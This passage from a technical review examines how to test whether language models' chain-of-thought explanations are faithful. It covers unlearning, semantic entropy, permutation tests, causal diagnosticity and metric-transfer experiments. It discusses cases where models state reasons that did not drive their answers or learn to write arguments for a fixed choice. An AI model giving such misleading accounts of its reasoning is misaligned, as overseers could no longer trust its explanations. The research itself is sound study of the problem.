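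Zaman and Srivastava ran into an extreme case of this limit. When they marked the suggested answers with black squares and tested LLaMA-3 8B on OpenBookQA, the model's direct answer did not match the chain's answer for any of the chains that the hint test had flagged, so they had no chains to run FUR on.

Long chains are a practical obstacle. Unlearning alone took about two and a half hours for each model and dataset, with chains that mostly had four to ten steps. Current reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before answering, and each sentence would need its own round of training. Tutek and colleagues suggest finding the steps most likely to matter and unlearning those first. That would save time and reduce the number of chances for an accidental change. Like activation patching, FUR requires access to the model's weights.

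FUR can only erase what the chain says. Sun and colleagues point out that it therefore ignores anything that shaped the reasoning without appearing in it, such as a hint in the prompt. A chain that never mentions the hint can still pass, because unlearning its sentences may well change the answer.

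## Measuring effects on free-text answers with semantic entropy

Free-text answers to the same question can differ by chance in meaning as well as in wording. Suppose we ask a model twice, "Which household object refracts light?" It may answer "eyeglasses" the first time and "a magnifying glass" the second, because models usually pick each word at random, weighted by the probabilities they compute. If we had edited the question before the second run, the edit would seem to have changed the answer.

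To tell whether an edit affected a free-text answer, we therefore have to ignore differences in wording and check whether the remaining change is larger than the variation that occurs without any edit.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a model's answers are once differences in wording no longer count. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

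1. **Sample.** Ask the model the same question several times (they used ten) with its usual randomness.
2. **Group.** Put two answers in the same meaning cluster if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. **Compute the entropy.** Find the probability P(c) of each cluster c and calculate

SE = − Σ P(c) log P(c)

Two answers count as having the same meaning only if each entails the other. "Reading glasses" entails "eyeglasses", but not the reverse, so they count as different answers. The judging model is also given the question, because a short answer like "Paris" entails nothing by itself. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

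Suppose ten answers to the question about refraction fall into three clusters:

| Meaning cluster | Answers | P(c) | −P(c) log P(c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eyeglasses, spectacles | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Magnifying glass | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Glass of water | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all meant different things. If we compared exact strings instead of meanings, ten different wordings would give 2.30 even though seven name the same object.

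This calculation uses the discrete version, which only counts answers. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but many companies don't release these probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

Both versions come out too low, according to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of such measures. A small sample can easily miss rare meanings. One correction, which Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested, estimates the true number of meanings as

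KN / (N − n₁)

where K is the number of clusters in the sample, N the number of answers and n₁ the number of clusters with only one answer. The example gives 3 × 10 / (10 − 1) = 3.3, a hint that the model might have a fourth answer that ten samples didn't catch.

### What semantic entropy was designed to detect

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong and arbitrary answers. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one, when only the random seed changed.

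In tests on 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for plain entropy over word sequences and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. AUROC is the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one. The models belonged to the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, so these figures are not a guide to current systems, but they show that grouping answers by meaning removes a lot of irrelevant variation.

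The results from Farquhar and colleagues don't show what caused any answer, because all the samples for a given question came from the same prompt. The paper mentions rephrased and counterfactual inputs only as a possible extension.

### Meaning clusters as the outcome of an intervention

Semantic entropy can be extended to a causal test by sampling ten answers before the intervention and ten after it, clustering all twenty together, and comparing how the two sets are distributed over the clusters. The answers are clustered together because clusters from two separate runs might not correspond. It would also be sensible to hide from the judging model which answers came after the intervention. This procedure is an inference from published methods, not an established test of faithfulness.

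Its parts do have precedents. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares whole distributions of answers to measure how much a sentence in a chain of thought matters. The experimenters go back to the sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and keep the continuations that start with a sentence of different meaning. The sentence's importance is

D_KL [ p(answers with the sentence replaced) ‖ p(answers with the sentence present) ]

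where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is a causal measure of dependence on the reasoning.

Reasoning models often reintroduce a deleted idea a few sentences later, which hides its effect. A second version of the measure therefore uses only runs in which the idea never returns. However, the experimenters don't control which runs those are. The idea may not return because the model was already likely to reach a different answer, in which case the comparison is partly correlational.

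In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) intervene on a model's activations and test whether the meaning of its answer changes. They find the word that the model's later layers most consistently point to just before it answers, then push the activations towards or away from that word with increasing strength. The "causal robustness margin" is the smallest push that changes the answer's meaning. On one set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B had an average margin of 0.127 when it was right and 0.043 when it was wrong.

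The intervention is causal, but the researchers compared the margin with whether answers were correct, not with whether explanations were faithful. The margin's AUROC for detecting errors ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. The search also tries up to 100 pushes and stops at the first changed answer, so its results are reliable only if the model answers without random sampling. If random sampling alone changed the answer's meaning 2% of the time, 100 tries would produce at least one change with a probability of 87%.

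Effects on free-text answers can also be measured without clustering. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants a hint at the start of the model's reasoning and checks whether the final answer leaves out an element that it contained without the hint. This suits long answers, which rarely agree or disagree as a whole. It still needs repeated samples, because a model may sometimes leave the element out without the hint.

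Farquhar and colleagues split long answers into individual claims. They took 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. Regenerating a sentence hadn't worked, because the new sentence might be about the person's family instead of their job. An experimenter could follow a single claim through an intervention in the same way, though that is again an inference.

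### Why a difference in entropy can miss an effect

It is tempting to compute semantic entropy before and after an intervention and report the difference. But entropy depends only on how spread out the answers are, not on what they say. Suppose we change "refracts" to "reflects" and get this:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eyeglasses | 9 | 1 |
| Mirror | 1 | 9 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.33 | 0.33 |

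The edit reversed the answer and the entropy didn't move. The total variation distance, which the graded input tests also use, does register the change:

½ (|0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9|) = 0.8

So the main outcome should be a comparison of the two cluster distributions. Total variation is more practical here than the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it never exceeds 1, while the divergence between the raw frequencies can be infinite if a meaning appears only after the edit, which happens often with ten samples. Jia and colleagues found another problem with divergences in a model trained to repair code, where one of their divergence-based measures depended strongly on how uncertain the answer was initially.

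Entropy is still worth reporting as a second number, because it can distinguish a switch to one new answer from a scatter across many. Suppose the answers after the edit had instead been one "eyeglasses", one "mirror" and two each of four other objects. The total variation distance from the original answers would again be 0.8, but the entropy would be 1.75. In the first case the model switched to the answer the edit implies, whereas here the edit seems to have confused the model, as conflicting steps did with the small arithmetic models.

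### How much change to expect by chance

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out that comparing one answer before an edit with one after it can't show whether the edit had an effect, since each is a single draw from many possible answers. Even ten of each can mislead. Suppose the answers split 7 to 3 before an edit and 5 to 5 after it, a total variation distance of 0.2. If we pool the twenty answers and divide them at random into two groups of ten, we get a difference at least that large about 65% of the time. For the reversal from eyeglasses to mirrors, we get a difference as large as the observed one in only about one of every 900 random divisions.

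This is a permutation test, and Rauba and colleagues based their method on one. They turn each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) instead of assigning it to a cluster, and they measure how similar pairs of answers are. One set pairs the original answers with each other, and the other pairs each original answer with each answer given after the edit. The method compares the two sets of similarities, then repeats the comparison on shuffled answers to see how often a difference at least as large arises by chance.

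If similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the reversal is easy to detect, because 80% of pairs of original answers match, but only 18% of pairs match when one answer comes from before the edit and the other from after it.

However, the method can miss large changes. Suppose five of the ten original answers are eyeglasses and five are mirrors, and after the edit all ten are eyeglasses. The edit changed half the answers, but the method measures almost no effect, because 44% of pairs match within the original answers and 50% match across the edit. A permutation test on the cluster counts would detect the change, giving a probability of about 3% for a split this uneven. Including the similarities among the answers from after the edit would also detect it, since all of those answers match.

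Repeating the unchanged prompt may also set too low a threshold for counting a difference as an effect. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) note in *Testing for LLM response differences* that two questions with the same meaning can produce statistically different answers, so their test allows for the variation across a collection of similar questions. In the running example, we would test whether changing "refracts" to "reflects" changes the answers more than changing "household object" to "object around the house" does.

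Both tests are published as general tools for comparing a model's responses. Using them as the noise baseline for a faithfulness test is an inference, but a natural one, because an explanation shouldn't fail for leaving out a word if any rewording would have shifted the responses as much.

The main drawback is the computation needed for sampling. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the Oxford research group behind the method, puts the computation for one semantic entropy value at roughly ten times that for a single answer. A causal test has to repeat this computation for every edit.

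### Answers with no stable reason

Semantic entropy, measured before any intervention, can show whether there is a settled answer to explain. If ten sampled answers split 4, 3 and 3 across three meanings, "because their lenses bend light" may be a fair account of why eyeglasses were a candidate, but it can't be the full account of why the model said "eyeglasses" this time, since the random seed was part of the cause. Farquhar and colleagues published the method as a way to flag arbitrary answers. Using it to flag explanations of such answers is an inference.

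Removing the flagged questions would be a mistake, because an undecided model is probably the easiest to sway with a hint, and these questions could include the worst cases of hidden influence. High entropy also doesn't always mean the model is guessing. Pawar and colleagues give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, where 6, 7, 12 and 15 can all be right, depending on the jurisdiction.

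### Explanations that vary from run to run

One can measure the uncertainty of the explanation instead of the answer. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) first prompted GPT models to rate their confidence in their explanations. The ratings averaged 94% and did not help tell good explanations from bad ones.

They then had each question rephrased ten ways, or sampled five explanations for the unchanged question, and measured how well the explanations agreed. To calculate the agreement between two chains of thought, they divided the number of steps that have a match in the other chain by the total number of steps in both. An entailment model determined which steps matched. If two chains have three steps each, and two steps in each chain have a match in the other, the agreement is 4/6, or 0.67.

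Tanneru and colleagues concluded that less uncertain explanations tend to be more faithful and that uncertainty could serve as a test of faithfulness. The evidence is thin. They measured the faithfulness of chains of thought by cutting the reasoning short, which gives one score per dataset, so they had only five data points to compare. Four fit the expected pattern. Three of the datasets contained maths problems and two contained common-sense questions, and the type of question could easily affect both how uniform the reasoning is and how much the answer depends on it.

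For explanations that list important words, they replaced those words with synonyms and checked whether the new explanation listed the synonyms. A match shows that the explanation changes with the input, but not that the words affected the answer.

The faithfulness scores for chains of thought come from interventions, but the link between uncertainty and faithfulness is a correlation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper on question answering, adds statistical guarantees to estimates of explanation uncertainty, but these guarantees don't establish what caused the answer.

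### Edits that keep the meaning

In *ESI*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that a sound answer depends on a question's meaning, not its wording. They paraphrase the question or delete single letters from some of its longer words, then measure how much the model's probabilities shift.

Their outcome avoids clustering. They take the answer that the model gave to the original question, attach the same answer to the altered question, and compare the model's predictions at each word of it. The distance between two predictions p and q is

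H(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

which runs from 0 to 1. If the model gave two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the edit and 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the distance is 0.26. The final score averages these distances over all the words and edits, with more weight on words that the model was unsure of in the first place.

The score predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy did, and two or three altered questions were often enough. The edits are interventions on the prompt, so the measured sensitivity to wording is causal. But Li and colleagues validated the score against correctness, so using it to measure faithfulness is again an inference. If deleting a letter changes the answer, the answer depends on something besides the question's meaning, and an explanation that cites only the meaning is incomplete.

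Stability proves less, because the hiring model would look perfectly stable as long as the rewording left its keyword in place. Automatic judges also rated over 90% of the edits, but not all of them, as keeping the meaning, so some may have changed it.

*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison inside the model. It alters a part of the activations that stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. This affected next-word predictions far more in comparisons between texts with different meanings than in comparisons between paraphrases. The experiment provides causal evidence about activations but doesn't test any written explanation.

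### Entropy along a chain of thought

Several recent papers apply entropy to the reasoning itself. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) stops a reasoning chain after each step, samples a few final answers and measures their entropy. Chains whose entropy fell at every step had 2.5 times the odds of ending in a right answer. The total size of the fall barely predicted correctness (a correlation of −0.06).

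This is a correlation with correctness, and like any entropy difference, it can miss a change in what the answers say. A step that turned nine answers for eyeglasses into nine for mirrors would leave the curve flat, even though it would be the most influential step in the chain. The samples could support a causal test if someone compared the answers before and after each step. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction, reports that the length limit on the chain, the rule for splitting it into steps, the maximum number of steps and the definition of the outcome each change what the method measures.

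*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) uses semantic entropy to select training data for questions without known answers. It samples several chains of thought per question and, if their answers have low semantic entropy, keeps the majority answer and one of the chains that led to it. Because this selects for agreement, a chain that misrepresents how the model reached the majority answer can still be selected. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) defines an entropy over the meanings of the most recent reasoning steps, where a low value means the model is repeating the same ideas. In practice, its system decides when to stop using a repetition check that takes less compute. Neither method tests whether the steps influenced the answer.

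Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Consistency*, use "semantic entropy" in a different sense. They use an entailment model to estimate the probabilities that one step of a reasoning chain entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and then compute the entropy of those three probabilities. They do this for every pair of steps and compare the resulting table with the table for a chain that a person wrote. A closer match gives a higher "Alignment Score".

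The score involves no intervention, and resemblance to human reasoning is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The score is also a flawed measure of coherence, because the entropy is zero whether the entailment model assigns all its probability to two steps contradicting each other or to one entailing the other. A chain that contradicts itself throughout could therefore get the same score as a sound one.

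Jia and colleagues' sufficiency condition also uses entropy. They compute it with a separate model that reads the reasoning, so it measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not whether the model that wrote the reasoning used it.

### Low entropy does not show that an explanation is faithful

If the hiring model cites "strong experience" every time it accepts a CV with the keyword, the semantic entropy of both the decision and the explanation is zero, even though experience had no effect on the decision. Because a model can repeat a false reason as reliably as a true one, low entropy shows only that the outputs agree with each other.

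Low entropy doesn't even show that the answer is right. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that in some datasets, when all sampled answers to a question meant the same thing, they were wrong nearly half the time. Semantic entropy is zero for all these questions, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing. Over all questions, its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.77.

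Semantic entropy can perform worse on newer models. Pawar and colleagues found that when models answered a question wrongly, the sampled answers formed a single cluster in 39% of cases on one dataset and 99% on another. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across seven datasets.

Part of this may come from their clustering, which grouped answers by embedding similarity instead of two-way entailment. In one of their examples, a model gave the right day and month but 2021 instead of 2022. Embeddings of two such dates can be very similar, so the 99% may include answers that differed in the detail that mattered. This would be a serious problem for a causal test, because an edit that changed the year in the answer would seem to have no effect.

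Common misconceptions are a clearer case of consistent error. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite such misconceptions. The area under the curve was 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 across the four models they compared. Probes trained on the models' activations scored 0.80 to 0.94 on the same questions. Cho and colleagues attribute semantic entropy's low scores to the models asserting misconceptions confidently, so that the spread of answers reflects what the models believe and not whether it is true.

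These failures matter less if we use meaning clusters only as an outcome. A model that answers "mirror" ten times out of ten is wrong, but it gives a steady baseline, so a large shift after an intervention will stand out. But if an edit only lowers the probability of "mirror" from nearly 100% to 95%, there is still about a 60% chance that all ten new samples will be "mirror". Where the model's probabilities are available, an outcome like ff-soft would detect this small shift.

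### When the clusters are wrong

These measurements depend on grouping answers correctly by meaning. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. The most common mistake was to put wordy refusals that all meant "I can't answer that" into different groups. This could produce a false effect in a causal test. If an edit makes the model refuse more often, its refusals may be split across several groups, making the model appear uncertain even though it consistently refuses.

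How fine the clusters should be depends on the question. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the judging model separated answers that gave a full date from those that gave only the year, which made a consistent model look uncertain. OATML describes the opposite mistake, in which the judging model treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which of them encephalitis inflames. An experimenter should decide before the intervention which differences would count against the explanation, and then read a sample of the clusters to check that they reflect those differences.

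Some kinds of answer, such as code, need a different test of sameness. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that entailment models put all the sampled programs into one cluster for over 80% of Python and SQL prompts, whether or not the programs did the same thing. Grouping the programs by what they do gave between 1 and 11 clusters on Python. If an intervention changes a line of reasoning about code, the experimenter should therefore run the resulting programs and compare their outputs.

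## How the tests themselves are tested

To check a faithfulness test, researchers need to compare its results with a model's true reasons. Nobody has a list of those reasons, so researchers build cases in which they know the reason, or have good grounds to think they do.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes two ways to check a faithfulness test. Experts can label chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful, or researchers can design tasks whose output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed. Sun warns that the resulting "ground truth" may not carry over to other tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to letting people judge faithfulness also applies to expert labels.

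### Two models with one answer and different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, plant the reason themselves. They measure diagnosticity, which is how often a metric scores a known faithful explanation above a known unfaithful one. Earlier work on highlights used random highlights as the unfaithful ones, but random text doesn't make a coherent explanation. Their version, causal diagnosticity, gets its unfaithful explanations from edited models:

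1. **Choose a question**, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?"
2. **Edit two copies of a model.** One copy gets the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and the other gets the same claim about London. Both should now answer "no".
3. **Write an explanation for each copy.** "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the Berlin copy and unfaithful to the London copy.
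4. **Score both explanations on one copy.** On the Berlin copy, a good metric gives the Berlin explanation the higher score.
5. **Repeat** for many questions and compute

D(F) = (1/|Z|) Σ d(u, v)

Here F is the metric, Z is the set of explanation pairs, u is the faithful explanation in a pair and v the unfaithful one. The value of d is 1 if F scores u higher, 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0 if F scores v higher. A metric that gets 60 pairs right, ties on 20 and gets 20 wrong has a diagnosticity of 0.70. Random scores would give about 0.50.

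There are four tasks:

- **Fact-checking.** Is Rihanna a singer? One copy learns that she is a researcher, the other that she is a lawyer.
- **Analogy.** Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? One copy learns that the capital of France is Lyon, so it can't use the relation between a capital and its country. It can still answer "France" because Paris is a city there.
- **Counting.** How many of countertop, grape and kiwifruit are fruits? If a copy learns that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture, the answer is still two.
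- **Multi-step questions.** Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has seven? One copy learns that Baldwin has three, the other four.

Zaman and Srivastava tested six metrics. Four are the ways of damaging a chain of thought that Lanham and colleagues introduced. The graded score for cutting short, inserting mistakes and filler is

s = p − p′

where p is the probability of the model's answer with the explanation in place and p′ its probability after the damage. For paraphrasing the score is 1 − s, because a harmless rewording shouldn't change the answer. The other two metrics are CC-SHAP, which compares the input words behind the answer with those behind the explanation, and simulatability, which here means whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. CC-SHAP has two rows below because it also works for explanations that follow the answer. Each cell gives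 the diagnosticity for Gemma-2-9B and then for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filler | 0.893, 0.828 | 0.810, 0.561 | 0.843, 0.630 | 0.585, 0.682 |
| Cutting short | 0.838, 0.756 | 0.859, 0.534 | 0.724, 0.566 | 0.435, 0.468 |
| Inserting mistakes | 0.427, 0.534 | 0.639, 0.590 | 0.579, 0.614 | 0.402, 0.542 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.525, 0.556 | 0.430, 0.535 | 0.385, 0.425 | 0.525, 0.448 |
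| CC-SHAP, reasoning first | 0.598, 0.559 | 0.939, 0.318 | 0.506, 0.539 | 0.488, 0.442 |
| CC-SHAP, answer first | 0.540, 0.554 | 0.898, 0.345 | 0.466, 0.551 | 0.658, 0.438 |
| Simulatability | 0.507, 0.501 | 0.501, 0.501 | 0.500, 0.499 | 0.512, 0.502 |

Sixteen of the 56 scores are at or below 0.5, the score expected by chance. Only the filler test significantly beat chance on every task with both models. Zaman and Srivastava say no other metric significantly beat chance on the multi-step questions, but CC-SHAP's 0.658 for Gemma looks like an exception, because a random metric would score within about 0.07 of 0.5 in 95% of cases on that task's 200 questions.

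On the analogy task, CC-SHAP scored 0.939 with Gemma and 0.318 with Qwen, so with Qwen it usually favoured the unfaithful explanation. In this task the faithful explanation must be about cities and the unfaithful one about capitals, because both copies accept that Paris is a city in France. A metric that responds only to this difference in wording could therefore score very high or very low without detecting the model's reason.

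### Scoring choices that changed the ranking

In their first preprint, from February 2025, Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all the metrics they tested often failed to beat chance. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, and the filler test scored only 0.280 on fact-checking with Gemma. In the version published that November, the filler test scored 0.893 on the same task with the same model. CC-SHAP's fact-checking scores are identical in both versions, so it was probably the scoring that changed and not the explanations.

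The preprint counted ties as failures. This lowered the scores of yes-or-no metrics, which often give both explanations in a pair the same verdict. With Qwen on fact-checking, the yes-or-no filler test scored 0.008 when ties counted as 0 and 0.500 when they counted as 0.5. These figures imply that about 98% of the pairs were ties, so the low score came almost entirely from ties rather than from rating the wrong explanation higher.

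The graded filler test scored 0.828 on the same task. Across the four damage tests and four tasks, the graded version beat the yes-or-no version in 12 of 16 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions involved paraphrasing. This supports Siegel and colleagues' case for graded scores, though the advantage is much smaller than the preprint suggested.

The preprint also had a seventh metric, the word-insertion test, which scored 0.000 on every task. Zaman and Srivastava later dropped it because it requires the model to write a new explanation after each insertion, while their method, causal diagnosticity, supplies fixed explanations. The zeros were therefore not evidence against the test. For the same reason, causal diagnosticity can't evaluate most tests that change the input.

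The other change was to include the sign of the effect in the score. The preprint used only the size of the change in probability, |p − p′|. For example, if an unfaithful explanation lowers the probability of the model's answer to 0.60, and replacing the explanation with dots raises it to 0.95, the signed score is −0.35. The unsigned score is 0.35, which makes the explanation look faithful even though it made the answer less likely.

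Keeping the sign of the change makes sense for three of the damage tests but not for paraphrasing. A paraphrase that raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.95 now scores 1.35, while one that leaves it unchanged scores 1. The paraphrasing test is supposed to measure stability, so the unsigned change suited it better. The test's poor results in the published version may be partly due to this formula.

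### Why the filler test does so well

The filler test may also succeed for a reason that doesn't involve the filler. Suppose the model gives the same answer after the faithful explanation and the unfaithful one. If that answer has probability a after the faithful explanation, b after the unfaithful one, and c when dots replace the explanation, the two scores are a − c and b − c. The faithful explanation therefore gets the higher score whenever a is greater than b, whatever c is.

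The dots therefore cancel out within each pair, and the filler test only compares how confident the model is in its answer given each explanation. A metric that measured this confidence directly, without any intervention, would do about as well.

Zaman and Srivastava's variations fit this account. In the main experiment they replaced each character of the explanation with three dots, so longer explanations produced more dots and c could differ slightly within a pair. When they replaced the whole explanation with a single "...", Qwen's diagnosticity rose from 0.828 to 0.948 on fact-checking and from 0.561 to 0.786 on analogies. They attribute the improvement to a more natural input, but stars, dashes, dollar signs and paragraph marks all gave the same scores, as one would expect if the filler cancels out.

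The filler test can still be useful when researchers compare explanations of different questions, because c then varies and the intervention matters. But high diagnosticity is weak evidence that the intervention works as intended.

### Edits in the prompt and explanations written to order

Zaman and Srivastava make most of the edits in this study by putting the new fact at the start of the prompt and asking the model to use it, without changing the model's weights. An unfaithful explanation then contradicts a sentence in the prompt, and a drop in confidence may reflect that contradiction more than how the model reasons.

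They also wrote the explanations for the models, using templates or GPT-4o, because explanations that the models wrote themselves didn't always mention the planted fact. They checked both choices with Qwen. The filler test's scores were:

| Set-up | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt edits, supplied explanations | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
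| Weight edits, supplied explanations | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | not tested |
| Prompt edits, model's own explanations | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |

For the weight edits they used MEMIT, which finds the layers where a model stores a fact and changes them. They found a significant difference between the two kinds of edit only on fact-checking, and none between supplied and model-written explanations. They conclude that neither choice substantially affects the overall results.

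That conclusion seems inconsistent with the table. The best metric fell to about chance on two of three tasks with weight edits and on all four with the model's own explanations, where paraphrasing ranked first. Averaging over tasks hides some of this, because the filler test's score rose on analogies but fell elsewhere.

Failed edits may explain part of the drop. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether an edit had worked by testing whether the edited model found the faithful explanation less surprising than the other one. With prompt edits, it did for nearly all fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies, and they call their main analogy results unreliable. Weight edits worked much less well on fact-checking, so the 0.498 there is weak evidence about the metric. But on counting, the weight edits were more successful than the prompt edits, and the filler test still fell to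 chance. On analogies and counting, the model's own explanations often failed to reflect the edits, which makes the labels on those explanations doubtful.

The check is also easy to pass when the prompt is edited, because a model assigns high probability to a sentence that repeats the prompt, whether or not it uses the fact to answer.

One of their examples suggests that a model can fail to use a fact planted in its prompt. The prompt states that Satchel Paige, a baseball player, plays hurling, and the question is whether he plays baseball. With the supplied explanation that he plays hurling, "no" has a probability of 0.96. Cutting the explanation to "Satchel Paige profess" lowers the probability to 0.05, even though the planted fact is still in the prompt. The broken-off word may have contributed to the drop, but the "no" seems to have come from the explanation rather than the planted fact.

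If so, an explanation naming some other sport might also have produced "no". A test of dependence on the reasoning should then give both explanations a high score, but causal diagnosticity would treat the tie as no better than chance. The labels concern explanatory faithfulness, while the damage tests measure dependence on the reasoning. A low diagnosticity can therefore mean that a test is poor or that it measures something other than explanatory faithfulness.

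Larger models didn't make the results more stable. For instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the filler test's diagnosticity on analogies fell from 0.934 with 7 billion parameters to 0.218 with 72 billion, while on counting it rose from 0.663 to 0.903.

### Training on one test and measuring with the others

Another way to examine the tests is to train a model to do well on one and see how its scores on the others change. If two tests measure the same property, improving on one should usually improve the other. Sun and colleagues built a framework called FaithMATE for this in May 2026. It doesn't require knowing the model's true reasons, but it shows only whether the tests agree. Sun and colleagues don't claim to verify whether any metric is valid.

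For each question they sampled 40 chains of thought, scored them with one metric and kept the highest and lowest scorers. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain (supervised fine-tuning) or to favour it over the worst (direct preference optimization). The transfer from training metric fᵢ to another metric fⱼ is

δ(fᵢ, fⱼ) = fⱼ(c′) − fⱼ(c)

where c is a chain from the original model and c′ one from the trained model. If training on filler raises the unlearning score from 0.20 to 0.24, the transfer is 0.04.

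The models were Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and the datasets OpenBookQA and LogiQA. There were five contextual metrics (the four damage tests and CC-SHAP) and one parametric metric, the share of reasoning steps whose unlearning changes the answer. They used CC-SHAP only for measuring. The table counts how often the other metric improved:

| Trained on | Measured with | OpenBookQA | LogiQA |
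| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A damage test | Unlearning | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Unlearning | A contextual metric | 24 of 30 | 23 of 25 |
| A damage test | A different damage test | 45 of 72 | 51 of 72 |

Contextual training improved parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of faithfulness go together, but that parametric training transfers more consistently and is the more reliable target.

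The evidence for that asymmetry is weak. The LogiQA figure is out of 25 instead of 30 because they excluded the run in which they trained Llama on the unlearning metric by imitation, since its contextual scores were exceptionally poor and four of them fell. With that run included, the figure is 24 of 30. CC-SHAP also inflates the count, because it rose in 54 of 60 runs regardless of the training target. On the four damage tests alone, parametric training succeeded in 36 of 48 cases, slightly fewer than the 40 of 48 in the opposite direction.

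Training gains transferred less consistently among the damage tests than between those tests and unlearning. Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 runs. Sun and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because paraphrasing measures stability, while the other damage tests measure sensitivity. Results also depended on the model. Five of the eight failures to improve parametric faithfulness occurred with Gemma on LogiQA.

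The successful transfers were small on average. Training directly on the unlearning metric raised it by 0.048 on OpenBookQA, training on filler raised it by 0.040, and training on inserted mistakes raised it by only 0.010.

There is some more direct evidence that the tests share a signal. For 15% to 25% of questions, the chain that scored highest on unlearning also scored highest on a given damage test. If the two rankings were unrelated, the same chain would come first in both for about 2.5% of questions.

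### More faithful reasoning, or a better fit to the test

Preference training improved the metric it targeted in 29 of 30 cases, but the reasoning may not have become more faithful. Some of the chains with the largest gains give reason to doubt that it did.

In one example, Qwen has to say which wheel would stop a car quicker. Before training, it reasons that dry brake pads give the most friction and then chooses wet ones. After training, it still chooses wet ones, but writes that water "acts as a bonding agent" and increases friction. Its score on the test that cuts its reasoning short rose from 0.19 to 0.92. Sun and colleagues correctly describe this as better consistency between reasoning and answer, but the score would be the same whether the model had come to rely on a false belief about water, which would make the explanation faithful, or had learned to write an argument for whatever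 it was going to choose.

Other gains came from changes in presentation. On a question about how we can see that fur colour is inherited, Qwen originally stated early on that parents pass it down. After training, it went through the options before choosing one, and its score for cutting short rose from 0.00 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in after-the-fact justification, but the test keeps only the beginning of the chain, so a model can also score higher just by putting the decisive point later. In eight cases where only the score for inserted mistakes rose sharply, training had mainly removed repetition. A shorter chain gives the model fewer chances to recover from a wrong word, so its answer changes more easily.

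The formula for the damage tests makes some shared gains almost automatic. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.80 with the reasoning and 0.70 without it, and training makes the model more confident whenever it reasons. If the probabilities become 0.90 and 0.70, the score doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. This could happen on several damage tests at once without any change in how the model uses its steps. Such a general improvement is likely, because accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every run, by an average of 7.8 percentage points after imitation and 6.3 after preference training.

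The score also rises if the model gets worse at answering without its reasoning. Sun and colleagues combined the weight changes from training on filler with those from training on cutting short. Llama's filler score was 0.155 originally, 0.179 after training on filler alone, and 0.380 with the combined changes. Interpreting that last increase requires knowing whether the model's direct answers got worse.

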